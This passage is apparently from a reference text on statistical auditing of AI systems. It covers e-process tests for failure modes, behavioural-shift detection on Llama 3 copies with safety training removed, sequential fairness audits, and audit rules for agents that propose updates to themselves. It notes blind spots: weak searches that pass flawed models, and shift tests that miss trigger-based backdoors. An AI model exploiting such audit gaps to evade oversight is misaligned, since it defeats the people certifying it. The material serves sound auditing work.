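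Drug researchers met this problem in trials meant to show that a new drug is as good as an old one. Senn (1993) points out in *Inherent Difficulties with Active Control Equivalence Studies* that finding a difference shows the trial was able to detect one, but finding none may mean only that it was not, for instance because neither drug works on the patients enrolled. Suppose there is an even chance that the drugs are equal and, if they are not, an even chance that the trial can detect the difference. With a 5% false positive rate, finding no difference raises the probability that the drugs are equal to at most about two-thirds, however many patients the trial enrols. If the trial were certain to be capable of detecting a difference, that probability would approach one as enrolment grew.

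Senn argues that swapping the null and alternative hypotheses does not solve this problem. An auditor has a partial remedy that a drug company usually lacks. The auditor can plant a fault in a copy of the model and check whether the search finds it.

### Two opposed null hypotheses

Auditors who look for failures usually choose each test based on earlier results and stop when they think they have seen enough. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) study what such an audit can prove when it may include only 10 to 50 cases. They define a failure mode as a subgroup that makes up at least a set share of all cases (5% in their experiments) and on which the model's accuracy is below a threshold q. In each round, the auditor picks a subgroup, draws a case from it at random and scores the model's answer.

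These audits test two null hypotheses at once. The model's null is that no failure mode exists. The auditor's null is that the search will succeed, meaning that from some point in the first m rounds onward, every subgroup the auditor picks is a failure mode. Rejecting the model's null shows that the model has a failure mode, and rejecting the auditor's null means that the model has passed this particular search.

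Each null has its own e-process, which works like the bets in the skill exam. Suppose q is 0.83 and the auditor bets that the chosen subgroups have 70% accuracy. A wrong answer multiplies the wealth for the first null by 0.30/0.17, or 1.76, and a correct one multiplies it by 0.70/0.83, or 0.84. If the true accuracy is 83% or more, this wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the auditor keeps drawing from a subgroup with 58% accuracy, the wealth reaches 20 after a little over 20 cases on average.

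The same bet loses money on average against a subgroup with 79% accuracy, even though that accuracy also counts as a failure. Zhou and colleagues therefore update the assumed accuracy as results come in. They also split the starting money among bets that begin in different rounds, so that an auditor who takes 30 rounds to find the weak spot has not already lost all of it.

The second bet is that the chosen subgroups are good, and it starts at round m. With an assumed accuracy of 93%, a correct answer multiplies the bet's wealth by 1.12 and an error multiplies it by 0.41, so the fastest possible pass takes 27 correct answers in a row. If m is 40, the model can pass at round 66 at the earliest.

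Zhou and colleagues prove that before round m, no valid test can reject the auditor's null with power above its error rate. Until then, an auditor who is about to find a failure mode may have exactly the same results as one who never will. A test would therefore pass the model as often in the first case, where passing is an error, as in the second. Unlike the other futility rules in this reference, which determine when an auditor should stop, m is the minimum number of rounds an auditor must search before declaring that the search has failed.

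The two nulls cannot both be true, because a search cannot settle on a failure mode that does not exist. Each test can therefore use the full 5% significance level without raising the overall chance of a false rejection above 5%.

### When a failed search supports certification

A pass shows only that at least one of the subgroups the auditor picked from round m onward met the threshold. An auditor who draws from easy subgroups will see many correct answers and reach a pass quickly.

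Zhou and colleagues require a consistent auditor before a pass can count as a certificate. If any failure mode exists, the accuracy of the subgroups that a consistent auditor picks must eventually settle below q. An auditor can achieve this by sampling widely and training a second model to predict where the first one makes mistakes. With a consistent auditor, the two null hypotheses become exact opposites as m grows without limit, so rejecting the auditor's null supports the claim that the model has no failure mode.

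This holds only as the number of rounds grows without bound. With m at 40, a method that would eventually find any weakness may still not have found it by round 40. The 5% limit covers a false pass only when the search would have settled on a failure by round m, so it does not protect against a search that is too slow.

In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the results of an audit depended heavily on the auditor. They simulated models answering GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions, and made some of the models weak in chemistry. An auditor who knew about the weakness could expose it after 15 to 25 questions, but auditors who followed sampling plans fixed in advance often passed the weak models. These passes correctly rejected the auditor's null, because those plans would never have concentrated on chemistry, but a reader could easily mistake them for evidence that the model was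 sound. On models with no weakness, the better searchers needed many more questions to reach a pass, because they kept testing the areas where the model did worst.

### An AI system that reads clinical notes

Zhou and colleagues also audited a real language-model pipeline that reads hospital notes and extracts facts about patients' lives, such as whether they have stable housing or someone to call. Experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The pipeline agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% for identifying high-priority patients to 100% for the date of last drug use. Eleven of the 28 categories fell short of the 0.83 threshold.

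An audit of randomly chosen comparisons would tend to approve this pipeline, since 88% is above the threshold. The search was meant to make it fail the audit. The automated auditor did not know how accurate the pipeline was in each category. It began with 20 random comparisons, then used the text of the notes and category definitions to predict where the pipeline would go wrong. The researchers repeated the audit 40 times, with m set to 40 and a cap of 400 comparisons.

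The auditor learned to sample the weak categories more often. The correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84. The version with adaptive bets and staggered starts detected the failure most often and with the fewest comparisons, apart from an auditor told in advance which categories were weak.

Each category makes up only 3.6% of the comparisons, so no single one is large enough to count as a failure mode, but any two weak categories together are. The list of 11 is also uncertain. With 81 notes, an observed agreement of 79% has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so a category like that may well exceed 83% on other notes. The categories at 58% and 68% are much stronger evidence that the pipeline has a real weakness.

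### Testing whether a model's behaviour has shifted

A regulator who has approved a language model may want to know whether later updates have changed it. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed a test for this that uses only the models' answers. The auditor gives each prompt to the approved model and the current one, and a scoring program rates both answers from 0 to 1 on a property such as toxicity. The null hypothesis is that the two distributions of scores differ by no more than a tolerance, ε.

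A small neural network, φ, learns from earlier prompts to tell the two models' scores apart. If b is the approved model's score on the next prompt and b′ the current model's, the auditor's wealth is multiplied by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε.

The distance between the models is the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network could achieve. If that distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε, so the wealth does not grow on average. The auditor declares a shift when the wealth reaches 20.

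The tolerance, ε, reduces the test's wealth on every prompt. With ε at 0.0038, it divides the wealth by about 45 over 1,000 prompts, and the network has to make up that loss before the test can detect a change. ε is hard to choose because the distance has no everyday unit and depends on the network. Richter and colleagues took 0.0038 from the distance between Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, and the same model with different settings for randomness and answer length, so the test allowed changes of that size.

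The first experiment ran the test with no tolerance on ten copies of Llama 3 with their safety training removed to varying degrees. Even for the copies closest to the original, the test detected the change almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. Comparing the original with itself produced false alarms less than 5% of the time. With a tolerance (ε) of 0.0038 and up to 4,000 prompts, the test detected a shift in toxicity every time in five versions trained on unrelated tasks such as writing code.

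The test failed to detect the change in roughly one in five runs on the closest copies. Richter and colleagues prove that the test will eventually detect any shift larger than the tolerance, provided the network keeps learning well enough and the number of prompts is unlimited. An auditor who stops at 2,000 prompts without detecting a change has not shown that the model is unchanged, and the test has no second bet that could show it.

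In one audit, researchers compared a larger Llama 3 with Aya, a multilingual model, on translation, using up to 600 prompts in each of ten runs, and detected no significant difference. The tolerance was 0.0604, the distance between Llama with and without worked examples in its prompt. To reach a wealth of 20 in 600 prompts, the network's bets would have had to gain about 6.5% per prompt on average, so the audit would probably have missed a shift only slightly larger than the tolerance. The actual shift may well have been close to the tolerance, since Aya's average translation score was 0.123 and Llama's with examples was 0.121. The result is therefore compatible with a shift just inside or just outside the tolerance.

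The test also measures average behaviour, so it can miss a backdoor, a hidden change that appears only when someone uses a particular trigger.

### An audit that can end in three ways

Some tests whose null hypothesis is that the model is good enough can accept that hypothesis as well as reject it. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) audited programs that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The null hypothesis was that the gap between men and women was at most 5 percentage points, either in how often the program predicted a high income or in how often it recognised people who had one. After each person, the auditor calculated the ratio between the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting explanation with a gap above 5 points and under the best-fitting one with a gap of at most 5 points. The audit stopped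 when this ratio crossed one of two Wald-style thresholds, or ended without a conclusion after at most 4,000 people. The thresholds do not guarantee the error rates for this kind of test.

When the auditor saw only the program's decisions, there were 20 audits for each of eight combinations of program and fairness measure. Of these 160 audits, 111 reached the right verdict, 2 reached the wrong one and 47 were inconclusive. Accuracy is 69% if the inconclusive audits count as errors, as they do in the paper's comparison with a fixed-size test, and 98% if they are excluded.

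Most of the inconclusive audits had gaps close to the tolerance. Two programs recognised high earners unequally, with gaps of 7.5 and 8.2 points, and 70% to 80% of their audits ended without a verdict. The fixed-size test was right every time on these two programs, but it used all 3,362 high earners in the dataset, and the correct answer was calculated from the same people. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how accurately either test would assess a program on new people.

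### Recording an inconclusive verdict

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) sets out rules for agents that propose changes to their own instructions, memory or tools. A proposed update replaces the current version only after passing a fresh audit and a limited trial in real use. The audit can accept the update, reject it or remain inconclusive. It rejects an update that broke a fixed rule or that the data show falls short. Rejected and inconclusive updates both leave the current version in place, but Lonkar says they should be logged separately.

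An engineer might object that this makes no practical difference, because the update stays out either way. The running audit is a good place to test the objection. Suppose half the submitted models have a 5% error rate and half have 10%. All four of these models end without a certificate:

| Result of the audit | Chance that the model is one of the good ones |
|---|---|
| 17 errors in 239 items | 55% |
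| 20 errors in 239 items | 12% |
| 12 errors in 100 items, then stopped on a forecast | 3% |
| 40 errors in 239 items | less than one in a million |

The objection is right that none of the four models should go into use today, but wrong about what to do next. A developer who reads "failed" beside the first model may spend weeks repairing it, when it is probably good enough already and more testing would take less work. The fourth model does need repairs, and testing it further would waste effort.

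Lonkar's own pseudocode loses this information, because it returns "Reject candidate" whenever any condition fails. In the paper's simulation, between 24% and 47% of the updates that were real improvements did not pass with 5,000 observations in each sample, while all of them passed with 20,000. A program that followed the pseudocode would log those that did not pass as rejected.

Lonkar allows an auditor to resume an inconclusive audit only if the plan provided for more sampling or the method remains valid under repeated looks at the data. An e-process remains valid under repeated looks, so *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), a study of how language models handle words such as "this" and "here", keeps every comparison that reached neither threshold open to more data. The fixed 239-item plan does not provide for more sampling, so a model with 17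 errors needs a new audit with its own error allowance.

The objection is stronger when updates are easy to produce. If an agent proposes hundreds a week, its owner may sensibly drop every update that does not pass and never look at the log. Even then, the share of inconclusive audits would show whether the audits are too small to detect improvements.

In an audit that searches for failures, the objection does not hold even for today's decision, because a model that has not failed normally stays in use. If the auditor records "no failure found" as a pass, the model is released, whereas if they record it as inconclusive, someone still has to decide whether the search was good enough. An auditor who abandons such a search can report how many cases they tried, how they chose them, why they stopped and how often the same search found a planted fault. If 100 prompts produce no harmful output,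 the auditor can say that the harm rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 3%, but not that the model is safe on prompts they did not think to try.
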